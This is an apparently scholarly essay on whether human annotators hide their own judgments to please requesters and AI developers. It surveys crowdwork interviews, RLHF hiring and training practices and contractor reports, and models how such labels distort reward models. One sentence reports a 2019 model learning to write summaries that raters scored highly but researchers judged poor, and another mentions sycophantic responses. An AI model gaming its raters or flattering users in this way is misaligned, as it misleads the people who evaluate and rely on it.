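Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, asked annotators what would help them with confusing questions. They received 207 responses and discarded 59 as spam or incomplete. Respondents often found sentiment and other subjective ratings confusing. For such questions, 69% wanted to know the question's purpose, 50% wanted more context, and 35% wanted to know which platform would use the labels.

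Huang and colleagues recommend that requesters explain a task's purpose, which is sensible for many tasks because an annotator who knows that her labels are for a children's website can apply a suitable standard. But the purpose is also the most informative cue a requester can give. Orne's participants tried hard to discover an experiment's purpose, and these annotators want to be told it. If a company explains that it is collecting ratings to show that its new model is more polite, annotators will know what it hopes to find.

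### When the requester asks for a personal view

More recently, in *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked annotators for their own perspectives and tried to make that request unmistakable. Thirty people on Prolific rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a skincare advertisement. They then highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged them with parts of their identity, such as gender or class, and explained the connection. Five of them later gave hour-long interviews.

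People readily gave different answers. When the skincare advertisement promised "the flawless fairness you truly deserve", one woman wrote that this made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, while another took it to mean that she wasn't pretty enough for society. Neither seems to have been looking for a safe answer. So annotators will give personal and conflicting judgments, at least when the requester pays a fair rate, offers no definition that settles the matter and asks for personal judgments.

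But the request for a personal view was also a cue. Before rating anything, annotators had to describe how their ethnicity, gender and ability had helped or harmed them. Afterwards they had to say how their identity had shaped their rating, so they could easily infer that the researchers expected identity to matter. One woman first rated the job advertisement "very fair", then pointed out on reflection that its requirement for native English speakers might exclude people who speak the language perfectly. She may have thought harder, as Arzberger and colleagues believe, but she may also have noticed that she was expected to find something unfair.

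Another woman tried to tell her interviewer which part of her identity was behind one of her answers: "Well, I don't know. I presume it's gender. Would age come into it?" Arzberger and colleagues take this as a sign that she recognised the limits of her own perspective. She also sounds like she was trying to find out which answer the interviewer wanted.

Others wrote almost nothing. One man's whole explanation was "Women". Arzberger and colleagues suggest that such people chose to hold back, perhaps because the questions were too personal or because crowdwork rewards speed. Another annotator said she hadn't mentioned her approval of a passage in the job advertisement because she thought it was obvious, so a requester who read only her written answer couldn't have known whether she approved.

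### How far to trust these accounts

Interviews can show that a way of thinking exists, but not how common it is. Hettiachchi and colleagues had trouble recruiting and stopped at nine annotators. If five of nine randomly chosen annotators put the rules first, the share among all annotators could be from about 21% to 86%. These nine weren't randomly chosen, since they had all volunteered for a video call with a stranger.

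The interview was also a Mechanical Turk task, and the interviewers were the requesters who would decide whether to approve it. An annotator who tells a requester that she always follows instructions is giving the answer a good annotator would give, whether or not it is true. When P-8 said that "you should get what you're paying for", she may have meant requesters in general or her interviewer in particular. Interviewers in this field tend to have experience on the requester's side. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which included interviews with ten people, acknowledges that everyone on the interviewing team had managed annotators or labelled data for research, but that none had been a crowdworker.

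The most believable remarks are those least likely to please a requester. P-3 had nothing to gain by admitting that his mood affects his labels, and neither did P-8 when she said that she sometimes refuses to yield. P-9's joke about his overlord doesn't flatter requesters either, but it does assure them that he will do as they say.

Annotators may also exaggerate how much money matters to them. Antin and Shaw (2012) tested this on Mechanical Turk with a list experiment, which lets people admit to a motive indirectly. One group sees a list of harmless statements and reports only how many apply to them. A second group sees the same list plus a statement such as "to make extra money". If the first group averages 2.0 statements and the second averages 2.7, about 70% of people must have that motive. If 85% claim it when a researcher asks directly, some are exaggerating.

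According to *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017), Antin and Shaw tested four motives: making extra money, killing time, having fun and gaining a sense of purpose. Annotators in the United States over-reported all four, especially money. Those in India over-reported a sense of purpose but under-reported fun and killing time.

All nine of Hettiachchi and colleagues' interviewees were in the United States, so they may have overstated how much money motivates them. But Antin and Shaw asked why people work on the site, not why they choose a particular label, and someone who works there partly for fun can still fear having work rejected. The American annotators may also have over-reported every motive because people tend to agree with whatever a direct question suggests. That would itself be a demand effect, and it could affect interviews as easily as surveys.

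Annotators also sometimes lie to requesters rather than give them whatever they ask for. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 80% said they would answer untruthfully if a question seemed to invade their privacy, and 52% said that questions about their age had this effect. These answers cast some doubt on other studies that relied on annotators' self-reports, including the one with 109 people.

Interviews may miss some of requesters' influence, because annotators who absorb a requester's taste without noticing would honestly say that they had used their own judgment. If the Bangalore student who praised the interviewer's frame rate believed what he said, he would have told anyone that he had judged the video on its merits. Elisabeth noticed the change in her view only because the client had contradicted her so bluntly.

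### Stated rules and guesses

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation for *The Consensus Trap* and concluded that annotators in insecure work put compliance with requesters ahead of honest opinion, to avoid losing money. P-9 fits that description well. But when annotators described compliance in the interviews, they were mostly following written rules rather than guessing what a requester would like.

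| Who | What they described | What decided the label |
|---|---|---|
| P-8 | Using a definition she doesn't always agree with | A written rule |
| P-4 | Keeping to the guidelines and asking for more when they are thin | A written rule |
| P-9 | Avoiding subjective answers because requesters might not pay | A written rule, perhaps also a guess |
| Elisabeth | Accepting the client's correction | The client's explicit decision |
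| P-4 | Assuming that hate speech involves a call to violence | A guess based on earlier tasks |
| Nati | Imagining what the client would value | A guess about the client |
| P-1 | Using his own idea of hate speech when the task gives none | His own judgment |
| P-6 | Taking his own stance | His own judgment |

None of these people clearly described requester-pleasing, in which an annotator guesses what the requester wants beyond the written rules and lets that guess overrule their own judgment. P-8 overruled her own judgment, but she did so to follow a written definition. Nati guessed, but had no opinion of her own to overrule. P-4 may have come to believe that hate speech requires a call to violence, in which case her label reflected her own judgment. P-9 comes closest, because requesters who reject work on subjective grounds presumably haven't written those grounds down, so an annotator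 who wants to satisfy them has to guess.

Hettiachchi and colleagues also watched what annotators did with borderline tweets. P-2 reread the criteria. P-8 looked up unfamiliar words in an online slang dictionary. P-6 leaned towards marking a tweet as hateful, because he saw no excuse for making people uncomfortable. P-3 wanted a third option for borderline cases and, without one, chose "hate speech" for a tweet that didn't bother him but sounded aggressive. None of them said they chose a label because the requester would probably prefer it.

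That is weak evidence against the idea that annotators constantly guess at requesters' tastes. These annotators were explaining themselves to the requester, and it is awkward to tell a requester "I thought you would like it." They would also have decided much faster under ordinary conditions. The 109 annotators in the other half of the study spent about 15 seconds on each tweet, and a person who makes hundreds of such choices in a day may not know afterwards why they chose as they did in the close cases.

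## How AI developers select, check and correct the people who rate responses

The crowdworkers in those interviews mostly worked alone and learned what a requester wanted from a page of instructions. AI developers often know the people who label their preference data much better. They or their vendors test annotators before hiring them, explain what a good response looks like, go over their mistakes, have other people check their work and decide who stays. The developer's opinion can influence the labels at each of these steps.

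Developers often judge annotators by agreement, the share of comparisons on which an annotator and a researcher choose the same response. Agreement can rise through requester-pleasing, when annotators learn to hide judgments that differ from the researcher's. It can also rise without requester-pleasing, because the developer chose people who already shared its view or taught annotators a standard that they now apply sincerely.

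An agreement rate can't distinguish these causes. Suppose a developer tries out 100 annotators. Half of them agree with its researchers on 80% of comparisons and half on 60%, for an average of 70%. If the developer keeps only the first half, agreement rises to 80%. If it keeps everyone and explains its standard well, annotators may come to share the researchers' view of more comparisons, and agreement could also reach 80%. It could also reach 80% if nobody's opinion changes but annotators hide a third of their disagreements with the researchers. In that case, one label in ten misstates what the annotator thinks.

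### The hiring test

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose about 40 contractors from the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI to work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked several responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI measured how often their answers matched the researchers' own labels. Candidates also wrote responses to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers set no strict pass mark, but they looked for about 75% agreement on both labelling exercises and an average of 6 for the writing.

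This selection procedure may have rewarded candidates for hiding their own judgment. A candidate who wants the job has the same reason to guess the researchers' answers as an annotator who suspects a gold question, so the test could admit people who are good at predicting the researchers' judgment as well as people who share it.

Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of annotators from the same vendors, without screening them or using their labels for training. The unscreened annotators agreed with one another 77.3% of the time and the screened ones 72.6%, the opposite of what we would expect if screening had selected unusually like-minded people. The gap is probably too large to be chance, although the two groups may have rated comparisons of different difficulty. The unscreened group also preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3, about as often as the screened group did,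 so that result didn't depend on who passed the screening test.

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) presents this kind of screening as a way to get high-quality feedback. It describes researchers choosing "super raters", the annotators who agree with them most.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, checked annotators' writing instead of their labels. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be good judges of its responses. About 20 people on Mechanical Turk had produced some 80% of the data, and the researchers continued to work with those among them whose conversations were the most sophisticated and varied.

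Annotators on that project had little to gain from guessing which response Anthropic preferred, but they had good reason to make their conversations interesting. Bai and colleagues suspected that, because the researchers discouraged repetition, some experienced annotators might have drifted towards "more esoteric interactions". Annotators may therefore have tried to please the researchers through their prompts rather than their labels.

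### Written guidelines

The InstructGPT researchers told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Suppose one response gives a user the dangerous instructions he asked for and another refuses. An annotator could prefer the first for training and the second for evaluation without changing her mind about either. She would be following the researchers' instructions both times, so neither label would simply record her own preference.

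Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their annotators' preferences were influenced by the instructions, by the fact that the annotators received them "as a paid job", and by who gave them. They also said they were partly training the model on their own preferences as researchers, and called for more study of how different instructions change labels. In effect, they acknowledged that demand effects were possible, but they didn't say how large the effects were.

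Good guidelines can reduce guessing. Early in the project, annotators had to say whether a response was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the response. They replaced it with more specific questions, such as whether the response contained violence or denigrated a protected group.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) gives evidence that a clearer question can raise agreement by itself. Annotators who gave one overall preference between two responses agreed with one another 61.65% of the time. When annotators rated helpfulness and safety separately, with the rest of the procedure unchanged, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Their agreement with the researchers also rose. To give an overall preference, annotators must decide how much safety matters compared with helpfulness, and people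 differ on that. Separate questions remove this source of disagreement without anyone having to hide an opinion. They also let the developer set the balance later, during training.

Annotators don't always apply a standard they have read. Bai and colleagues mostly let annotators decide for themselves what was helpful, but told them that "lying isn't helpful" and to reward only responses that were also honest. Annotators still often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. The researchers hadn't expected them to do much fact-checking, and few people would click on every link. An annotator can sincerely accept a rule about honesty and still reward a false answer because she didn't check it.

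*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the technology news site 404 Media, describes more recent OpenAI guidelines, based on leaked documents. It reports that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to improve ChatGPT's responses. A contractor reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several responses. The documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter users and agree with them) and to stop presenting itself as if it were human.

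Many people enjoy flattery, so contractors who chose the response they liked best might reward it. OpenAI has a good reason to want them to put that preference aside, and a contractor who marks down a flattering response she enjoyed is following her instructions. But one of the guides also describes an excellent response as "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and a contractor has to judge how warm is appropriate by her own taste or by guessing at OpenAI's. The leaked guides are good evidence that OpenAI taught a standard, but they can't show what contractors privately thought of the responses.

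OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information before contractors see a prompt, but acknowledged that some can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human reviewers to improve its models.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which is public, sets out how the company's models should behave and says that those already released don't yet fully match this description. A contractor who knows that her client is OpenAI can read the document and get a fairly good idea of which response the company would prefer, even in cases her instructions don't cover.

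Google's guidelines changed while annotators were working with them. In September 2025, the Guardian published Varsha Bansal's interviews with ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates AI responses for Google (reproduced on Antonio Casilli's blog: Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*). One of the annotators, Rachael Sawyer, said that Google's model was not allowed to use racial slurs at all until February 2025, when it was allowed to repeat a slur if the user had typed it first. The Guardian saw a GlobalLogic document from April with a similar rule. Google said that its policies on hate speech had not changed.

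If Sawyer is right, annotators had to label a repeated slur a violation in January and acceptable in March because the rule had changed, even if they found it offensive both times. Another annotator told Bansal that the guidelines changed too fast for anyone to enforce them consistently, so some people were probably still applying old rules.

### Practice items and feedback

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Scale AI mixed benchmark items into the real work to estimate how far it could trust each annotator. Even so, the model learned to write summaries that the annotators rated highly but the OpenAI researchers thought were fairly poor. After this result, the researchers taught annotators more intensively for their 2020 project on summarising Reddit posts.

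In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues made agreement between annotators and researchers a central aim. They defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments", and hired annotators because they couldn't make all the comparisons themselves. Annotators were therefore doing their job when they set aside their personal taste and applied the researchers' standard.

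The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few annotators, and wrote instructions. New annotators then completed paid training. After some of the practice comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough went on to the real work.

During the main project, between 10% and 20% of each annotator's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could see who disagreed with whom and show annotators these cases. There was a chat room for difficult comparisons, and the researchers held office hours and sometimes made video calls to discuss disagreements. They kept good annotators for the whole project and fired the lowest performers. Because they paid by the hour, a single unwelcome label didn't directly reduce an annotator's pay,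 but a pattern of them could get the annotator fired.

Stiennon and colleagues gave annotators instructions that listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance. The instructions said there were no hard rules for weighing these qualities against one another, and that this was "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website". Much of the standard was therefore unwritten, and annotators learned it from corrections. The researchers explained their answers, which should have encouraged real learning, but agreement would also have risen if annotators had only got better at guessing what the researchers wanted.

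| Project | What annotators compared | How researchers used agreement | Agreement with researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Short summaries of Reddit posts | To select, correct and dismiss annotators | 77% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Responses to a wide range of prompts | To screen candidates | About 75% sought at hiring |
| Bai and colleagues | Responses in open-ended conversations | Only to evaluate annotators afterwards | About 63% |

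Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. The 14-point gap between the first and last rows can't be treated as the effect of selecting and correcting annotators, because the tasks were too different. Harder comparisons could account for much of the gap. Within Stiennon and colleagues' project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the strongest on the easiest.

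The 77% is less impressive than it looks for another reason. It comes from one subset of the data, on which the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, a difference within sampling error. Across all the comparisons used for training, annotators agreed with researchers about 73% of the time. So the annotators agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

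Discussion had a much larger effect. The researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, and about 80% of the time on the easiest ones they hadn't. Perhaps one of them pointed out a mistake the other had missed, or one gave in to end the argument. Annotators had similar discussions with the researchers, who also decided whether to keep them on.

Stiennon and colleagues also found that the majority answer of three annotators matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single annotator. This is about what we would expect if there were one answer that every annotator and researcher independently chose 83% of the time. Two such people would agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three would match a fourth 78% of the time. The remaining disagreement therefore looks more like individual slips than a taste that annotators shared and researchers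 didn't, though the annotators may once have had such a taste and either lost it or stopped expressing it.

In most batches, the researchers included comparisons between summaries from the same early model and summaries written by people, and recorded how often annotators preferred each. These rates stayed about the same throughout the project. They might have changed if constant feedback had been steadily pushing annotators towards one kind of summary. But the annotators had already been through training by then, so the comparisons couldn't detect anything they had learned to hide in their first week.

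### A second opinion

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second annotator often gave detailed feedback on the first one's work, and the first could respond. Being able to respond makes it easier to disagree openly, since an annotator with a good reason for her answer can explain it instead of changing it.

One GlobalLogic employee described a harsher version to Bansal. After she rated a pair of responses, other annotators rated the same pair, and those who disagreed held a "consensus meeting". She said "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli told Bansal that people with more cultural capital or more motivation tend to sway such groups.

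This is the clearest account among these sources of an annotator hiding her view, because someone who gives in to bullying presumably still holds it. But it comes from one anonymous person, and the pressure she described came from a colleague, not from Google. Such pressure could push labels toward whatever the more forceful colleague preferred. It would count as requester-pleasing only if the quieter annotator gave in because she thought her colleague knew what Google wanted.

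Google told the Guardian that its suppliers employ these annotators. It said their ratings are one of many data points that help it measure how well its systems work, but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Google's statement didn't mention the meetings, and GlobalLogic declined to comment. If this is accurate, forced agreement would make Google's measurements look more certain than they should, but wouldn't directly affect training.

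A former annotator for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, similarly complained that a reviewer with no expertise in business had marked down a response by the annotator, who was a business expert. According to the annotator, managers often avoided the work of a proper appeal and advised people to raise their average by doing more good tasks. The annotator called the projects "subjective but they like to say it is objective". When an appeal is hard to win, annotators can most easily protect their average by writing what the next reviewer will accept.

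That account appears in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a branch of the Communications Workers of America. The union released it in September 2025 (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). Between April and July 2025, the two organisations surveyed 160 people in the United States who do data work for AI, and interviewed 15 of them.

Respondents to the survey, which was first tested on union members, were recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to take part. The survey's percentages therefore don't describe annotators in general. Journalists' sources have the same problem. All ten of the people Bansal interviewed said they had become disillusioned with the job, and Cox invites people who review prompts for OpenAI or Anthropic to contact him in his article. The leaked guides and the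 GlobalLogic document are more reliable in this respect, because their contents don't depend on how anyone feels about the work.

### Scores, suspensions and dismissals

AWU-CWA and TechEquity asked whether employers had clearly stated the measures annotators had to meet to remain in good standing. Only 14% of respondents said the measures were completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. The report gives the share who had ever been suspended as 31%, though it also calls this "nearly a quarter". Of those suspended, 88% went unpaid during the suspension.

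Vague measures make annotators feel less secure in their jobs, which gives them more reason to please. But as with other requesters' improvised tests, they can hardly tell which answers will please the requester. One former Outlier annotator was suspended for three months for violating "community guidelines", got what seemed to be an automatic reply from support, and returned only because a manager stepped in.

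Even a clear accuracy target can cause problems. One GlobalLogic annotator said the company expected 97% accuracy, based on documents that didn't cover the range of responses people had to rate. A careful person might meet that target if accuracy meant spotting factual errors. But if it meant matching someone else's judgment on comparisons like those in Stiennon and colleagues' project, honest annotators would fall far short, since OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, and only about 95% after discussing the comparisons. Annotators would be most likely to score 97% on such a test if they knew the reviewer's answer in advance.

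Annotators who can't tell what counts as a good answer still know how much time they have. One of Bansal's interviewees said her time for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, check and rate about 500 words per response. Another, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, said a supervisor had told her to "just get the numbers done". Hurrying may reduce agreement between annotators because they make more mistakes, or increase it because they all use the same shortcut.

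Andrew Lauzon, a union member who rated responses at GlobalLogic, said that when raters didn't know something, they were supposed to ask Gemini, Google's own AI, instead of doing their own research. If so, Gemini's answers helped determine the ratings of Google's AI. Two annotators who did this could agree perfectly without sharing the developer's view, learning its standard or hiding anything, because neither had made a judgment.

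Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, summarises a 404 Media investigation which found that several OpenAI contractors had been fired for using AI to do their work. So a contractor's dismissal doesn't necessarily mean that they disagreed with the developer.

Stiennon and colleagues also found that excluding the labels of annotators with lower agreement rates from the training data did not make the reward model more accurate.

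Evidence from outside the union also points to close monitoring. *Engineered Precarities* (2026), a report from the German development agency GIZ, draws on more than 35 interviews with experts. It describes software that measures data workers and can affect their pay, workload and evaluation, and warns that such systems can bring intrusive monitoring and leave workers uncertain. Like the union's survey, the report helps explain why annotators might hide a judgment, but it doesn't show them doing so.

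Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a story from the news agency AFP, covers lawsuits in which workers accuse Scale AI of failing to pay them, wrongly treating them as contractors, or exposing them to traumatic material. Scale declined to discuss the cases, but said that its rates are clear and at least equal to the local minimum wage, and that workers can stop a task at any time. These replies don't explain how it scores annotators who disagree with a reviewer.

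### Annotators who write the criteria

Some developers now pay professionals to write down what a good answer is, not just to choose between answers. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) describes a former content marketer, called by the pseudonym Katya, who found such work through the company Mercor. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic.

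Katya joined several hundred people who invented questions that a user might ask a chatbot. They wrote an ideal answer to each question, then a detailed list of criteria explaining what made it ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Managers referred only to "the client" and never told Katya whose model she was training or what the project was for.

Annotators usually receive the standard, but in this arrangement they supply it. Katya didn't know who the client was, so she couldn't look up its published principles or recall what it had liked before. She still had to satisfy her reviewers, and the client's view could influence her work through them.

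She also had good reason to want to satisfy them. Two days after she started, the project stopped without warning, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on an apartment. When another offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an induction 45 minutes after signing, she accepted it and worked until she had to sleep. This time she rated conversations against set criteria, including how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes many workers in a similar position, including professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates.

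Katya enjoyed the first job, and she doesn't describe changing an answer to please anyone. But a guess about the client could do more damage in a list of criteria than in a single label. Suppose someone in her position suspects the client likes cheerful answers and adds "friendly tone" to the list, although she prefers a plainer style herself. Everyone who later grades with that list will reward friendliness, believing they are following the client's rules.

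## What happens to a reward model when annotators answer for the developer

A developer sometimes hires annotators to put its wishes ahead of their own, so whether requester-pleasing harms a reward model depends on what the developer wanted the labels for.

### What a label is for

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the first, extension, annotators stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every response. They should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them whenever they like. In the second, evidence, annotators provide information the designers don't already have. This may be a fact, such as whether a medicine dose is correct, or a community opinion, such as whether people would find a joke offensive. In the third, authority, annotators help decide how the system should behave because they represent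 the public. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions count even when the designers disagree. They have this standing only as a random or representative group, and probably only if the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions.

If annotators are meant to extend the developer's judgment, requester-pleasing is close to the job. An annotator who enjoys chatty answers but picks the terse one because she thinks the designers would is doing what they hired her to do. If her choices are meant to be independent evidence, requester-pleasing is a fault, because the developer mistakes its own opinion for independent support. It is also a fault if annotators are meant to have authority of their own, just as a legislature is useless if its members vote however they think the government would like.

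Even under extension, a wrong guess about what the designers want is an error. When an annotator prefers one of two responses but guesses that the designers would choose the other, exactly one of those choices matches theirs. Following the guess therefore helps the designers only if it is right in more than half of these cases. An annotator who has carried over a mistaken idea from an earlier requester could serve the designers better by ignoring her guess and choosing the response she prefers.

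Designers sometimes want the truth or the community's opinion, and Coyne points out that annotators should then try to track that instead of the designers' own views. If a company wants to know whether a dose is safe, an annotator who marks it safe because the company's model suggested it has failed, even if the annotator's job is to answer on the company's behalf.

Coyne classes OpenAI's InstructGPT and summarisation projects as extension, because the researchers said they were training the models on their own preferences. Anthropic's 2022 project is closer to evidence, because Anthropic mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Choosing a label because the company would like it could therefore have been good work on the OpenAI projects but bad work on Anthropic's. Coyne also finds minor inconsistencies in both companies' methods. OpenAI asked candidates which groups'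 sensitive speech they could recognise, as if it wanted their independent knowledge. Anthropic's researchers discussed hard cases with annotators in a chat channel, which mixed the researchers' opinions into the evidence.

Annotators may not know whether they are meant to answer for the developer or for themselves. The InstructGPT instructions asked them to ensure responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without explaining whose idea of harmless to use. Coyne expects such instructions to produce a "hodgepodge", in which some labels follow the company's presumed wishes and others follow the annotator's own standards. Coyne offers no experimental evidence for this, but P-6 and P-8, two crowdworkers interviewed by Hettiachchi and colleagues, disagreed in this way about what requesters were paying for.

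Coyne recommends separate labels for separate questions. A company can reasonably set its product's tone, so extension suits questions of style. Factual accuracy and offensiveness call for evidence, and political controversies call for authority. A single preference label combines all of these questions, so an annotator who chooses the response she thinks the company would like may get the tone right but also reward a factual mistake.

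### Mixing two kinds of answer

A simple formula shows what such a hodgepodge does to a reward model. The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, the source of the curve that reward models use to turn scores into chances. If A is worth u(A) to an annotator and B is worth u(B), then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

Now suppose that in a share s of labels, annotators answer according to what they think the developer wants. Let d be the difference between A and B in the annotators' own eyes, and D the difference they think the developer sees. The chance that a label favours A becomes

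P = (1 − s) / (1 + e^−d) + s / (1 + e^−D)

Suppose answer A has several warnings and answer B is shorter and more direct. Annotators slightly prefer B, so d is −0.5 and A would win 38% of comparisons where they give their own preference. But they believe the developer strongly prefers A, so D is 1.5 and A wins 82% of comparisons where they answer for the developer. If they answer for the developer 30% of the time (s = 0.3), A wins 0.7 × 38% + 0.3 × 82%, or about 51%, of all comparisons.

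Most labels now favour A, although 70% of the labels are honest and most of those favour B. A reward model would score A half a point below B if it fitted the honest labels exactly, but about 0.04 points above B if it fitted all the labels.

In this example, the flip happens once s passes 28%. Nobody seems to have measured s among people who rate AI responses. Mummolo and Peterson's bonus for supporting a hypothesis would have needed to sway only about 11% to 15% of survey participants to produce the changes they saw. At s = 0.15, A wins 44% of comparisons and B stays ahead, but the same share would flip any pair on which at least 45% of annotators honestly preferred A. Requester-pleasing is therefore most likely to change the result when annotators' own preferences are nearly balanced.

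For the ranking to reverse, annotators also have to make similar guesses about what the developer prefers. Suppose s is still 0.3, but half of those labels come from people who think the developer prefers A and half from people who think, just as strongly, that it prefers B. A then wins 41% of comparisons, and the reward model would still rank B first, though with a lead of about 0.35 points instead of 0.5. Annotators who have all read the same instructions and examples, however, are likely to guess alike.

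### Agreement and numbers

Developers often take agreement between annotators as a sign of good data. If each of two annotators independently chooses A with probability P, they agree with probability P² + (1 − P)². The table applies this formula to the example.

| Share of labels that follow the perceived wishes of the developer | Labels favouring A | Agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|
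| 0% | 38% | 53% |
| 30% | 51% | 50% |
| 56% | 62% | 53% |
| 100% | 82% | 70% |

Agreement is highest when nobody gives an honest opinion, but it doesn't rise steadily with s, the share of labels given to please the developer. As s increases from 0%, agreement first falls to 50%, where the labels are split evenly between A and B, and then climbs. Agreement is the same at s = 0% and s = 56%, even though most labels favour B in the first case and A in the second. A developer therefore can't infer s from the agreement rate, whether it is high or low.

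Even high agreement among annotators can't rule out a shared guess about what the developer wants. A developer who screens annotators for agreement, or pays them for matching the majority, may increase s and see the result as an improvement.

Hiring more annotators doesn't help either. With 100 labels on this pair at s = 0.3, B would win a majority by chance about four times in ten. With 10,000 labels, it would win about three times in a hundred. The extra labels reduce the effect of chance, so the developer becomes more confident in a ranking that the annotators don't hold.

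Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same argument about annotators under sustained strain, who they suspect come to reward responses that offer immediate comfort. If a fraction f of labels comes from strained annotators, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting response by δ, the average chance rises by f × δ. Collecting more labels does not reduce this bias, even if the annotators never influence one another.

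When annotators' answers are correlated, their average becomes less precise, which is a separate problem from the error caused by a systematic shift. In a hypothetical example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the answers of people in the same group. Together they provide only about as much information as 48 independent annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that strain changes preference labels, but the arithmetic applies to any shared influence on answers, including a shared guess about what the developer wants.

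### From scores to responses

Training can turn a small error in the scores into a large change in what the model writes. In RLHF, the developer usually rewards the model for high scores but penalises it for moving too far from the version it started as. Call the strength of that penalty λ. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain, if the score difference between A and B changes by Δr, then under ideal training the odds of the model writing A instead of B change by a factor of

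e^(Δr / λ)

In the example, Δr is about 0.54 because A went from half a point behind to slightly ahead. With λ = 0.5, the odds of A roughly triple. With a weaker penalty, λ = 0.1, they rise more than 200-fold. If the starting model was equally likely to write either answer, then at this weaker penalty the mixed labels lead it to write A about 59% of the time, compared with less than 1% under honest labels.

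Real training differs from this in ways that could make the effect smaller or larger. A model can write many different responses to a prompt, and developers rarely collect many labels on the same pair, so the reward model has to generalise from features that recur across comparisons, such as warnings or a cheerful tone. If annotators guess that the developer likes warnings, they would act on that guess often enough that it could affect the scores of many responses, whereas a guess that the developer dislikes one particular joke would have hardly any effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has measured how large such effects are in actual systems.

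### Labels with no preference behind them

The mixture formula assumes that every annotator has an opinion, which she either reports or sets aside. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels in RLHF data don't reflect a genuine preference at all. They sort responses into four types:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but gives one because the task requires it.
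- A constructed preference is one that the annotator puts together on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the wording.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a misunderstood scale or a response that the annotator didn't read.
- A genuine preference reflects what the annotator values, and should stay fairly stable when the question comes up again.

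Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI responses, and found 44 cases in which one person had rated exactly the same exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator had scored a greeting, "Hello", and the model's ordinary reply at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. The researchers called this a non-attitude, since it is hard to think of any preference that would explain it. Another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference, because the answer could seem balanced or evasive depending on how the annotator looked at it.

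The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions don't describe RLHF labels in general, because the search picked out only inconsistent ratings. The researchers acknowledge that the classifications also depend on their own reading of each case. For example, the person who rated "Hello" three ways may have been clicking carelessly.

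Ghafouri and colleagues' second dataset was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people on Prolific rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100, using their own values and judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent in meaning. About one in six of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

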